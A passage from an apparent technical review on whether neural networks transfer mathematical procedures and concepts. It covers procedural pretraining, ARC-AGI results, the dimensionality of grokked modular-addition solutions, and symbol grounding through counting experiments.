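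In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) give more detail about what transfers. They first trained two-layer transformers on data from simple algorithms, such as balancing brackets or removing repeated symbols from a list. They then trained these networks on other tasks, along with new networks that had no earlier training. The table shows the accuracy for each condition in percent, averaged over ten runs. In the retrieval task, the network is given 30 pairs of markers and values and has to find the value that goes with a given marker.

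| Earlier training | Retrieval | Addition | Addition with reversed digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing repeats, all layers kept | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Removing repeats, only attention kept | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton, all layers kept | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from removing repeats, other layers from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

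Earlier training could make a network worse at a new task, as when training to remove repeats hurt later performance on addition with reversed digits. Part of a network could also be useful for a new task while the rest hid the benefit. Keeping only the attention layers raised retrieval accuracy from 18.9% to 88.9%, so these layers had learned something general, while the other layers had become too specialised.

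Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the gains had a simpler cause. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences removed the benefit, so training on just any data wasn't enough. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. After a brief warm-up, larger networks reached the same prediction error with less ordinary data, needing only 55% as much for English text, 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics problems.

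The details of the first task can matter a great deal. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, compared two kinds of simulated memory, a stack, which removes the newest item first, and a queue, which removes the oldest. If we add A and B, remove one item and add C, a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. The researchers trained language models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on sequences of these operations, then on ordinary text, and finally on questions that require several facts.

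The stack improved the smaller model's score by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, although the model was no better at predicting ordinary text. Models that started with the queue did worse than those with a random start. The stack helped mainly on questions that require chaining facts together, with no consistent gain on those that require comparing or merging them. On an artificial task of following up to four links between symbols, small transformers that started with the stack became nearly perfect, while those trained only on language still failed at four links.

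It is unclear why a stack helps with chains and a queue doesn't. Shinnick and colleagues also found that the same data helped much less when they mixed it with text, and not at all when they used it afterwards. Other types of data also seem to help. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports modest gains on school mathematics problems for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, after a warm-up on automata whose rules are themselves small neural networks.

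These results are compatible with the orbit study because they concern a different kind of knowledge. A network can carry over a general skill, such as keeping track of items or looking them up, without learning the quantities a scientist would use to describe its training data. The warm-up experiments are therefore stronger evidence that networks can transfer procedures than that they can transfer mathematical concepts.

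### Puzzles with a new rule each time

ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a hard case for transfer because each puzzle has a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape or to continue a pattern.

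Small networks have done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and 7 million parameters. The model starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and a list of working values. It repeatedly updates the working values, then uses them to revise the answer, repeating this cycle up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 45% accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, an earlier model with 27 million parameters, reached 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026).

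The Tiny Recursive Model scored higher than several much larger language models of its time, but the best large models have since overtaken it. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The small model's results are still notable for its size, and they fit the earlier evidence that repeating the same layers can make up for having few of them. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that later analyses also trace much of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success to repetition, and less to its hierarchy.

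The scores are harder to interpret as transfer, because these small models also train on the demonstrations from the test puzzles. The answers to the test grids stay hidden, but by then the network has already adjusted its parameters to each puzzle's rule. Solving the puzzle is then more like filling in a missing cell of a familiar table than like the in-context learning that He and colleagues studied. The benchmark allows this training, since its demonstrations are meant to be learned from, but the test then measures adaptation from new examples. Large language models can benefit from such adaptation too. *Universal Reasoning Model* describes earlier work in which temporarily updating the parameters for a puzzle worked better than keeping them fixed and relying on the prompt.

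A score of 45% doesn't show how much the network gained from other puzzles. The right control is a fresh network trained only on the test puzzles' demonstrations. If it did nearly as well, most of the score would come from learning each rule separately. If it did much worse, the other puzzles must have taught the first network something reusable. Keeping the test puzzles out of training and showing their demonstrations only in the prompt would also test whether the network can work out a new rule without changing its parameters.

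Augmentation complicates the comparison further. Researchers make extra training puzzles by rotating or reflecting the grids and by swapping colours. There are eight ways to turn or reflect a square, and keeping one of the ten colours fixed leaves 9! = 362,880 ways to rename the others, so a single puzzle has up to about 2.9 million versions. These versions add no new observations about the original rule, but they train the network to treat colour and orientation as arbitrary. Without them, the network would have to learn this from a handful of demonstrations or from other puzzles, where transfer would matter most.

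## How many dimensions a concept needs

Furuta and colleagues found that an embedding trained on addition can be worse than random numbers for learning another operation, probably because it consists mostly of a few sines and cosines. It isn't obvious how few directions a network needs, or whether using few directions causes it to generalise.

### Four meanings of "dimension"

Researchers use "dimension" for at least four quantities, which can differ widely within one network. The table lists their values for the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113.

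| Quantity | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding width | Numbers stored for each symbol | 128 |
| Effective rank | Directions the embedding really uses | About 10, if its five frequencies are equally strong |
| Dimension of the surface | Independent ways to move along the representations | 1 |
| Smallest faithful representation | Size of the smallest matrices that can stand in for the group | 2 |

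The researcher chooses the width before training, whereas the effective rank depends on what the network learns. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, compute effective rank from a grid's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the grid stretches its input along each of its independent directions:

sᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−s₁ ln s₁ − s₂ ln s₂ − …)

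Two equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 2. Values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75, because the weaker direction counts for less.

The numbers lie on a closed curve, which has only one dimension because one can only move forwards or backwards along it. The curve is still one-dimensional with five frequencies, even though it then lies in a ten-dimensional space, with a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

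A faithful representation of a group gives every element a different matrix. Two dimensions are enough for modular addition, which can be represented by rotations of the plane, and for the symmetries of a polygon, which also require reflections. The permutations of five objects need four dimensions. These dimensions are the sizes of the matrices, and a network may need more directions to store them. A rotation matrix contains only a cosine and a sine, but a 4-by-4 matrix has 16 entries, and all 16 vary independently across the 120 permutations.

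### Why two dimensions leave little margin

With one frequency, the clock method can add modulo 113 using only two numbers per symbol. Its weakness is the small lead, or margin, of the right answer over its nearest rival. At frequency k, an answer that is wrong by d trails the right one by

1 − cos(2πkd/113)

At frequency 1, the nearest rivals are the two neighbouring numbers. For a small angle x, 1 − cos x is about x²/2, so the lead is about (2π/113)²/2, or 0.0015. No other single frequency gives a larger lead. At frequency 10, for example, the nearest rivals are off by 34, because 10 × 34 is one more than 3 × 113, and the lead is again 0.0015.

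Using both frequencies helps because they have different near misses:

| Answer wrong by | Lead at frequency 1 | Lead at frequency 10 | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| 11 | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.195 |
| 34 | 1.314 | 0.0015 | 1.316 |

The combined lead is smallest for the neighbouring numbers, at 0.152, almost a hundred times the lead from one frequency. No other pair gives more than about 0.2, because 112 wrong answers have to fit in the space around the right one.

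The size of the lead matters because a network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To give the right answer a probability of 99%, a network using only frequency 1 would have to multiply its scores by about 3,400, while a network using both frequencies would have to multiply them by about 36. Larger scores require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises.

With m well-chosen frequencies, the lead shrinks with the modulus roughly as p^(−2/m). That is p⁻² for one frequency and p⁻¹ for two. If m grows in proportion to the logarithm of p, this factor stops shrinking. McCracken and colleagues reach the same conclusion for frequencies chosen at random. They estimate that the lead exceeds δm, with probability at least ρ, when

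m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Setting ρ to 1/2 and δ to about 0.156 reduces this to m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, so five random frequencies should have at least an even chance of a lead of 0.78. The derivation replaces the cosine with a parabola and assumes equally strong frequencies, so five is only a guide, though it matches the number that Nanda and colleagues found.

Networks with trained embeddings typically use three to seven frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A few networks used a single frequency, but only at the edge of the range of settings the researchers tried.

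The number of dimensions a network uses depends on its design as well as the task. A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer and no separate embedding uses every available frequency (56 for modulus 113). In the ideal case where all frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer scores exactly 56.5 below the correct one. Adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

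### One dimension can be enough

A network can even do modular addition without a circle. Suppose its first layer places each number on an ordinary line and adds the two inputs to get z = a + b. Three hidden units can then subtract the modulus when the sum is too large:

r = z − p · [ReLU(z − p + 1) − ReLU(z − p)]

The bracket is 0 when z is below p and 1 otherwise. The last layer gives each candidate c the score 2cr − c², which is (r − c)² below the score of the right answer, r. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, z is 8 and r is 1. The candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 1, 0 and −3, so 1 has the highest score, by a margin of 1.

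This solution needs only one dimension, but some of its parameters are very large. With modulus 113, one is 112², or 12,544, so weight decay would strongly penalise the solution. A network that receives numbers as arbitrary tokens would also have to learn their order first.

AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, supplied that order by giving a multilayer perceptron the numbers themselves. On modular addition, training and held-out accuracy rose together, without a grokking delay, but the network failed to generalise on modular multiplication. With a trained embedding of 128 numbers per symbol, it learned both operations after a delay.

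One dimension would also be enough for multiplication if the network ordered the numbers on the line by their exponents. Feeding in the plain numbers fixes an order that suits only addition. A wide embedding lets training find a suitable order for either operation.

All these experiments used embeddings of width 128, so they don't show how narrow an embedding could be. AlquBoj and colleagues focused more on how embeddings train. They attribute the delay in generalising partly to uneven updates, since each batch changes only the embeddings of the symbols it contains. Another cause they give is that the embedding is multiplied by the next layer's parameters, so progress in each depends on the other. Training the embedding with steps ten times larger made the networks generalise sooner on four tasks.

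Ordinary ten-digit addition has a similar structure, because placing the digits on a line makes their sums easy to compute, and a threshold can decide when to carry. This may help explain why the tiny adders, with five hand-set parameters or Zarechnev's 57 trained ones, can be so small. These figures count parameters, not dimensions. If a network with 57 parameters stored a separate embedding for each of the ten digits, it could use at most five numbers per digit, even if its other layers had no parameters. If it generated the embeddings from a formula, they could have many more dimensions.

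### What happens when the width is too small

Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, tested narrow networks directly. They inserted a bottleneck into a network for addition modulo 97, so that all information about the two inputs had to pass through a small number of values. They trained three networks at each width, for up to 50,000 steps:

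| Bottleneck width | Outcome | Median delay between fitting and generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Doesn't fit the training examples | – |
| 4 or 8 | Memorises only | – |
| 16 | Generalises | 15,000 steps |
| 32 | Generalises | 7,250 steps |
| 64 | Generalises | 5,500 steps |
| 128 | Generalises | 5,250 steps |

The number-line solution fits through a bottleneck of width 1, or width 2 if the layers can't add constants, so even the narrowest networks had enough capacity for it, although Kam and colleagues treat them as having too little. Training must have failed to find this solution. The strong weight decay in these runs may be one reason, since it penalises the large parameters the solution needs.

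The change between widths 8 and 16 fits the margin calculation. If a network passes on a sine and a cosine for each of its two inputs, each frequency needs four directions, so width 8 can hold two frequencies and width 16 can hold four. Trained networks usually use at least three. However, a network that adds the two inputs' sines and cosines, as in the pizza method, needs only two directions per frequency, so this explanation isn't certain.

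Kam and colleagues also built a network in which extra width makes no difference at all. It receives each number as a point on a circle, written as a complex number: ω^a for a and ω^b for b, where ω is one step round the circle. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two points and raises it to a fixed power k. For k = 2, a unit with weights u and v computes

(uω^a + vω^b)² = u²ω^(2a) + 2uv·ω^(a+b) + v²ω^(2b)

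Every hidden unit produces a mixture of the same three functions, so the network's output is also a mixture of those three, however many units it has. One of them is ω^(a+b), the target for addition. The target for a + 2b is not among the three, but it is included when k = 3. In general, the network has k + 1 functions and can represent ma + nb only when m + n = k, for small whole numbers m and n.

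The researchers call the model exactly solvable because they can determine what it can represent without training it, although they don't solve how training proceeds. Their prediction matched 584 of 585 runs. All 510 runs on tasks the network can't represent failed even on the training examples, and successful networks generalised without a delay. Grokking requires a memorised solution that the rule later replaces, and this network lacked the capacity to memorise one.

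Their next experiment let the network learn where to place its inputs. It then learned 38 of the 39 tasks for every k they tried, failing only on multiplication. They conclude that no encoding can make multiplication fit. Their proof covers every encoding of the inputs but assumes that the answers stay in counting order round the circle. For nonzero numbers, arranging both the inputs and the answers by their exponents would turn multiplication into addition. The number of dimensions a task needs therefore still depends on how the network has to express its answers.

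### Compression as a sign of grokking

Several researchers have noticed that effective rank falls around the time a network groks, and in some theories, pressure towards low rank causes the improvement. Mehendale and Chopra tested this with a one-layer transformer of width 128, trained on 30% of the sums modulo 97. Of 30 runs with different random starts, 29 generalised within 25,000 steps. All 29 fitted their training examples by step 250, but they reached 95% held-out accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

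The researchers call this 95% point the onset of grokking, although much of the rise in accuracy has already happened by then. The effective rank of the grid that feeds the network's hidden units began to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset, when held-out accuracy averaged 34%. It fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset on average, whether the onset came early or late. This compression therefore overlaps with the rise in accuracy but doesn't come before it.

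To test for causation, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one grid at a time from the start of training. They wrote the grid W as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so W can use at most r directions. Writing it this way changes training even when r is large, so their control was a product with r = 128:

| Limit on directions | Embedding limited: runs that generalised | Hidden-layer input limited: runs that generalised |
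|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 32 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

After an ordinary run, the solution needs only about 8 directions in the embedding and 13 in the hidden layer's input. Yet limiting the embedding to between 8 and 32 directions stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. This is evidence against low rank causing grokking, because imposing it from the start should then have helped. Training may need more directions to find the solution than the solution itself needs.

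A limit of 32 on the embedding did worse than a limit of 24, and with only five runs per setting, chance could have a large effect on the results. The embedding control took about 18,000 steps to reach the onset, against 10,500 for an ordinary network. If the limited runs stopped at 25,000 steps like the main ones, some may have failed only because training was too short.

A limit from the start also differs from compression that happens naturally midway through training. The researchers' second network, a multilayer perceptron, is better evidence on natural compression because it generalised before compressing. When its held-out accuracy passed 95%, its first layer still had an effective rank of about 116 out of 128, and compression began about 6,400 steps later. Compression therefore can't be a general cause of grokking. AlquBoj and colleagues also doubt that rank explains grokking by itself,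 because rank fell under all three training setups they compared.

The multilayer perceptron also shows how a count of directions can mislead. A common method deletes the weakest directions until accuracy drops. By this measure, the number of directions the network's first layer needed fell from about 110 to 65 after the network generalised. But accuracy depends only on which score is highest, and the right answer's lead had grown more than fourfold. The network could therefore lose more directions before any answer changed, even though its scores still depended on them. When Mehendale and Chopra instead counted the directions needed to keep the scores within 10% of their original values, the count stayed at about 122.

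In the transformer, the stricter count fell from 27–53 directions per grid to 8–13. Its embedding concentrated on about four frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, which accounts for the 8 directions there.

### The 16-dimensional transformer without a circle

Ootani found no circle in the digit embeddings of the 11,856-parameter transformer, which represents each symbol with 16 numbers. He trained 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10. How strongly a network's embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies was almost unrelated to how well it generalised. For modulus 10, networks that generalised better tended to have embeddings of lower effective rank, but this did not hold for modulus 7.

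A circle needs only two dimensions, so this result doesn't show that 16 are too few. The network had more dimensions than digits, so each of the ten digits could have its own direction and none had to share. The pressure to combine several frequencies is also weak at a modulus as small as 10, where one frequency already gives a lead of 0.19, more than a hundred times the lead at modulus 113.

Other features of the experiment may also have hidden a circle. The transformer had already been trained on ordinary text, and it used the same embeddings for input and output digits. Only 5 of the 42 networks for modulus 10 succeeded, so there were few solutions to examine.

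The networks that generalised had more periodic outputs, meaning the score for the right answer varied in regular waves across the addition table. Ootani treats this only as a consistency check, because the answers to modular addition are periodic. A network that gets them right will tend to have periodic outputs whatever its method.

### Few dimensions or a good arrangement

Neuroscientists have studied a related trade-off between generalising and being able to read out many different distinctions. Suppose a network represents the numbers 2, 3, 8 and 9 as the corners of a square, with odd and even on opposite sides and small and large on the other two. A linear probe trained to separate 2 from 3 can also separate 8 from 9, because the same direction distinguishes both pairs. But a linear probe can't separate 2 and 9 from 3 and 8, because no straight line divides the corners that way.

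If each number instead has its own direction, a probe can separate the four numbers in any way, but training it on 2 and 3 doesn't help it classify 8 and 9. The network is more flexible, but it no longer has the shared direction for "odd" that let the concept apply to new cases.

A slightly bent square gives both advantages, because the network can keep a strong shared direction for odd and even and add a weak one that separates 2 and 9 from 3 and 8. Bernardi and colleagues reported this combination in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020). They recorded from neurons in monkeys performing a task with several variables, and tested whether a decoder trained under some conditions worked under others. This held for several variables at once, and linear decoders could still read out many other distinctions from the same neurons.

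In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi found that training on several tasks can produce this kind of shared direction in artificial networks, which then learn related tasks from few examples. Training on a single operation table does less to preserve distinctions that other tasks would need, which fits the poor transfer of embeddings trained on addition.

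For modular addition, extra frequencies increase flexibility as well as the lead. With modulus 7, there are 128 ways to sort the seven numbers into "yes" and "no":

| Frequencies used | Directions | Lead of the right answer | Sortings a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 114 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 128 |

With one frequency, a probe can only separate a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle from the rest, so it can pick out 0, 1 and 2 but not 0, 2 and 4. A search for untaught concepts may therefore miss a subgroup just because the network doesn't use a frequency that separates it.

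The extra directions needn't harm generalisation, since each frequency follows the same rule for every number. Mehendale and Chopra's multilayer perceptron spread its first layer over most of the 48 frequencies available modulo 97 and still reached 100% held-out accuracy. Different training runs used different directions, so attaching one network's output layer to another's hidden layer gave only 1% correct answers. Rotating the hidden activations to line up raised this to 96%, which shows that the networks had learned nearly the same arrangement of the sums in different orientations.

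## Whether mathematical concepts need grounding in perception or action

A person who learns to add also learns that "3" applies to three apples or three steps. A network trained on an addition table learns how arbitrary tokens combine but never encounters three of anything, so one can reasonably doubt that its "3" is a number.

### The dictionary problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who interpret them. He imagines learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could not. He argues that a system that only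 manipulates symbols according to their shapes is in the same position, so any meaning its symbols have is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

An addition table resembles a tiny dictionary of this kind, because 2 + 4 = 1 relates each token only to other tokens. Applied to such a table, the argument runs as follows:

1. A token means a number to a system only if something other than tokens connects it to that number.
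2. The network's training consists entirely of relations between tokens.
3. The tokens therefore don't mean numbers to the network.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) interprets Harnad as criticising only symbolic AI, because he argued that neural networks aren't symbol systems. By his definition, a symbol system combines symbols according to explicit rules, in a way that can be interpreted systematically. John Searle, by contrast, directed his related Chinese Room argument at neural networks too. Harnad hoped that networks would help solve the grounding problem. For example, a network could learn which visual features distinguish horses from other animals, and so connect the word "horse" to horses.

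That solution requires sensory input, which a network trained on a table doesn't have. The network may fall outside Harnad's definition of a symbol system, but it still lacks the connection he was looking for. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the argument so that it covers such networks, claiming that statistical associations between representations don't amount to meaning without referents in the world.

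### Numbers as positions in a structure

Numbers are a difficult case for this argument because nobody can point to the number three, only to three of something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf proposed in 1965 that we treat numbers as "positions in structures". On this view, all that matters about 3 is how it relates to the other numbers, such as coming between 2 and 4. If so, a network that learns these relations may have learned everything there is to know about the numbers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that symbols in language may get their meanings from other symbols.

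We can use modular addition to check how far the relations between numbers determine which token stands for which number. Suppose we rename the five numbers by doubling each one modulo 5, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1, 4 becomes 3 and 0 stays the same. The sum 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true, as are the other 24 renamed sums. The renamed addition table is identical to the original, so we cannot tell from the table which token stands for 1. Multiplying by 3 or 4 works equally well. Only 0 can be identified, because it is the only number that gives itself when added to itself. With modulus 113, there are 111 such renamings, and again only 0 can be identified. Even 0 cannot be identified if the network has separate embeddings for its two inputs and its answers.

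This freedom is visible in trained networks. In the plot by Power and colleagues, the ring runs 0, 8, 16 and so on, so 8 is where 1 would be on a clock face. Each frequency puts the numbers round the circle in a different order, and nothing in the table favours the order in which 1 comes next to 0.

The structuralist reply therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. In the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, every number has a unique position. For example, 3 is the only number with exactly three numbers before it. A network trained on addition modulo 5 has learned a different structure, in which 1, 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so by the structuralist's own standard its "3" isn't the number three.

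However, training the network on multiplication as well, with the same tokens, removes this ambiguity without perception. Doubling no longer works as a renaming, because it turns 1 × 1 = 1 into 2 × 2 = 2, which is false. For any prime modulus, the two tables together give every token a unique position. Furuta and colleagues have already trained networks on both operations at once. But the tables still don't connect "3" to three objects. They apply equally well to turns of a wheel, and if we used them to count apples modulo 5, three apples and eight apples would get the same token.

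A structuralist can conclude that a network can learn a mathematical structure from relations alone, and that it then misses nothing about the structure's elements. Harnad's supporters can reply that this is a claim about what numbers are, and doesn't explain how a token comes to stand for one. The turns of a five-spoked wheel combine exactly like the numbers modulo 5, yet nobody thinks the wheel means anything by them. The structuralist needs a further premise to connect structure to meaning, such as that a system means a position in the structure when it uses that position to work out answers. Harnad's supporters can conclude that learning relations alone doesn't teach a network to apply "3" to apples, but not that the network has failed to learn the structure.

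### A robot that learns to count

*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) studies a network that connects number names to real objects. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited between one and ten coloured balls, one after another, and recorded an image and its joint positions at each ball. The researchers collected 1,188 of these sequences and kept 242 for testing.

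Their main network combines each image with the positions of two joints and passes the result to a recurrent network. At every step the network predicts joint positions, and at the end it outputs the count. Two comparison networks used images alone. One received only the final image, while the other averaged the features of all the images. The researchers also trained versions of the main network on joint positions that they had shuffled between sequences, so that the movements no longer matched the images. They ran each design with and without visual features pretrained on ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

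| Network | 94 sequences, not pretrained | 94 sequences, pretrained | 946 sequences, not pretrained | 946 sequences, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and joint positions | 90.1 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Images and shuffled joint positions | 90.2 | 96.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Final image only | 75.4 | 60.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 |
| Average of all images | 77.9 | 61.0 | 96.3 | 91.9 |

The paper emphasises the 36-point gap between 96.8% and the image-only networks' 60.6%, but pretraining had made the image-only networks much worse. Compared with the best image-only result, 77.9%, the advantage is about 19 points, and with all the training data it shrinks to 2.4 points. The tests used new sequences of at most ten balls, so they don't show whether the network could count beyond ten.

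Shuffling the joint positions made almost no difference to the count. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the movements don't supply useful information, and that predicting them helps by constraining how the network learns. They note that Di Nuovo and McClelland found something similar with robot fingers, where even signals that didn't match the images helped.

A simpler explanation is that a recurrent network could find the answer by counting its own steps, whatever the images show, because a sequence for N balls contains exactly N images. The image-only networks couldn't do this, because one received a single image and the other averaged its images, which removes their number. The researchers' maps of which parts of an image influenced the network highlight the balls, so counting steps may not be the whole explanation. But only the networks with joint positions were recurrent, so the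 experiment can't separate the effect of movement from the effect of reading in sequence.

The obvious control is the same recurrent network given only images. According to the paper's methods section, two of its main networks had no movement target, but according to the results, the same two were trained on shuffled movements, so it is unclear whether anyone ran this control. A further test would be to direct the arm at empty space on some steps, so that the number of steps no longer revealed the count.

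Shangguan and colleagues also looked for similarities between the network and animal brains. Of the 512 units in the first recurrent layer, 28% became more active as the number grew and 27% became less active. In both groups, the average activity closely followed the logarithm of the number, so the change from 1 to 2 was about as large as the change from 4 to 8. Some units responded most strongly to a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 8, much as neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys do.

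These number-tuned units are weak evidence that counting needs a body. The ordering of numbers in the recurrent layers was almost the same when the researchers shuffled the movements. Sequences with one ball were ten times as common as sequences with ten, and the researchers acknowledge that this imbalance could explain some of the similarities to human development. Earlier work they cite found number-tuned units even in an untrained image network.

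### Order from putting and taking

Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network without counts or number names. They imagined a child who puts small objects into a bowl, takes them out or shakes the bowl. The network received artificial images of the scene before and after one of these actions, with at most three objects, and had to identify the action. It converted each image into a point in two dimensions, and a classifier then compared the two points.

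On new scenes with up to three objects, the network made errors less than 1% of the time. The points for the images lay along a line, ordered by number of objects. This order held for images with up to 30 objects, the most tested. Taking the distance between zero objects and one object as a unit, the researchers could estimate the number of objects from an image's position on the line, though the estimates were slightly low for larger numbers. The result also held when the objects varied in size and contrast, so that overall brightness was a poor guide to their number.

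The ability to recognise actions didn't extend nearly as far, and errors increased as soon as scenes contained more than three objects. Images with zero to about six objects formed separate clusters, but larger numbers merged into broad groups. The network had therefore learned an approximate scale that extended well beyond its training, and exact categories for only a few small numbers.

Unlike the modular addition table, putting and taking distinguish one more from one less, but the task doesn't require the network to arrange the numbers in order. With at most three objects, only ten changes are possible (three by putting, three by taking and four by shaking), and a network could memorise them all. It could even do the task using only the number of objects modulo 3, because the three actions change this by 1, −1 and 0. Zero and three objects would then share a position, as on a clock face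 with three hours.

So the line probably depends partly on the images and the network's design as well as on the actions. Kondapaneni and Perona cite other networks that developed units sensitive to quantity while learning to reconstruct or classify images. To measure what the actions contribute, one could train the same network on the same scenes with a task unrelated to adding or removing objects. The network doesn't perform the actions itself. It receives each action only as one of three labels, which an onlooker could supply just as well as the child's own motor system.

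### Counting without perception

Networks can also develop a number line without images. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks on sequences of tokens. A network receives 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, then a signal to respond, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training but included them in the test sequences. They analysed networks that solved more than 99% of the test sequences.

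In the version with different tokens for demonstration and response, the recurrent networks behaved as if they stored a single count that rose with each demonstration token and fell with each response, and they ended the sequence when it reached zero. To test this causally, Grant and colleagues searched for the directions in a network's activations that carried the count and swapped their contents between sequences. A network that has counted seven tokens should produce three responses if it receives the count from a sequence of three.

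The swaps often produced the predicted responses, but how often depended on which directions were swapped. In one network with 20 hidden values, two neurons visibly tracked the count, yet swapping them produced the predicted responses only 39.9% of the time. Swapping a direction that combined several neurons raised this to 82.6%.

Swapping stored counts failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the stored count behaved more like a position on a scale than a separate symbol for each number. People's performance in many number tasks also depends on the size of the numbers and the distance between them. The researchers suggest that practice may partly explain the networks' results, because a network gets more practice with small counts, which it passes through whenever it counts to a large one.

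Small transformers with no position information could solve the same task without storing a running count. At each step, they went back over the whole sequence, adding 1 for every demonstration token and subtracting 1 for every response. A system can therefore match quantities perfectly without anything like a position moving up and down a number line.

The experiment shows that a network with no perception or body can still receive quantities as input. Seven demonstration tokens are seven things, unlike the token "7" in an addition table, which is one thing that we call seven. Harnad's dictionary contains only names, so the experiment doesn't count against his argument about tokens that only name numbers.

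### Addition with pictures of letters

The diffusion model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* is the opposite case, with images but no quantities. It learned addition modulo 23 with the handwritten letters A to W standing for 0 to 22. Given pictures of B and C, it has to draw a D, because 1 + 2 = 3. The researchers trained it on 90% of the pairs and held out both orders of a pair together.

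When each letter had a single image, the images worked much like tokens, and the model grokked after a long delay. The delay was much shorter with four images per letter. One plausible reason is that each pair of letters then had 16 possible pairs of images, which made memorising harder while the rule stayed the same.

With 256 images per letter, the original one-layer model failed to generalise, even when the researchers widened it. It succeeded after they added a layer that grouped different drawings of the same letter before the attention layer combined the two inputs. The new model reached about 94% accuracy, and a standard two-layer model did slightly better. At this coverage, elimination alone would narrow a typical hidden cell to about 1.2 candidates, so the accuracy is weaker evidence of addition than the Fourier features are. The researchers found those features with both one and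 256 images per letter.

Visual variety thus meant that the model also had to recognise the letters, but it left the method of addition unchanged. The researchers also found that, while removing noise, the model worked out the answer early and refined the drawing later. When they replaced the partly formed answer with a wrong letter, the model could correct it early on, but never from step 20 of 50 onwards.

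In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) distinguish the neural activity that encodes a symbol from the activity that encodes the concept it refers to. Recognising different drawings as a D is part of encoding the symbol. The letter D doesn't resemble three objects, and it stands for 3 only because the researchers assigned it that number. Perceptual input is therefore not enough to ground a number symbol in quantity.

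### Three claims about grounding

People who say that mathematics needs grounding may mean that a network can't compute without it, that grounding makes learning more efficient, or that symbols have no meaning without it. The first claim is false, because networks have learned modular addition from arbitrary tokens.

Whether grounding makes learning cheaper is harder to settle, because the experiments combine different ingredients:

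| Task | Images | Quantities in the input | Names for numbers | Adds two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with tokens | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot counting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recognising put, take and shake | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Matching a number of tokens | No | Yes | No | No |
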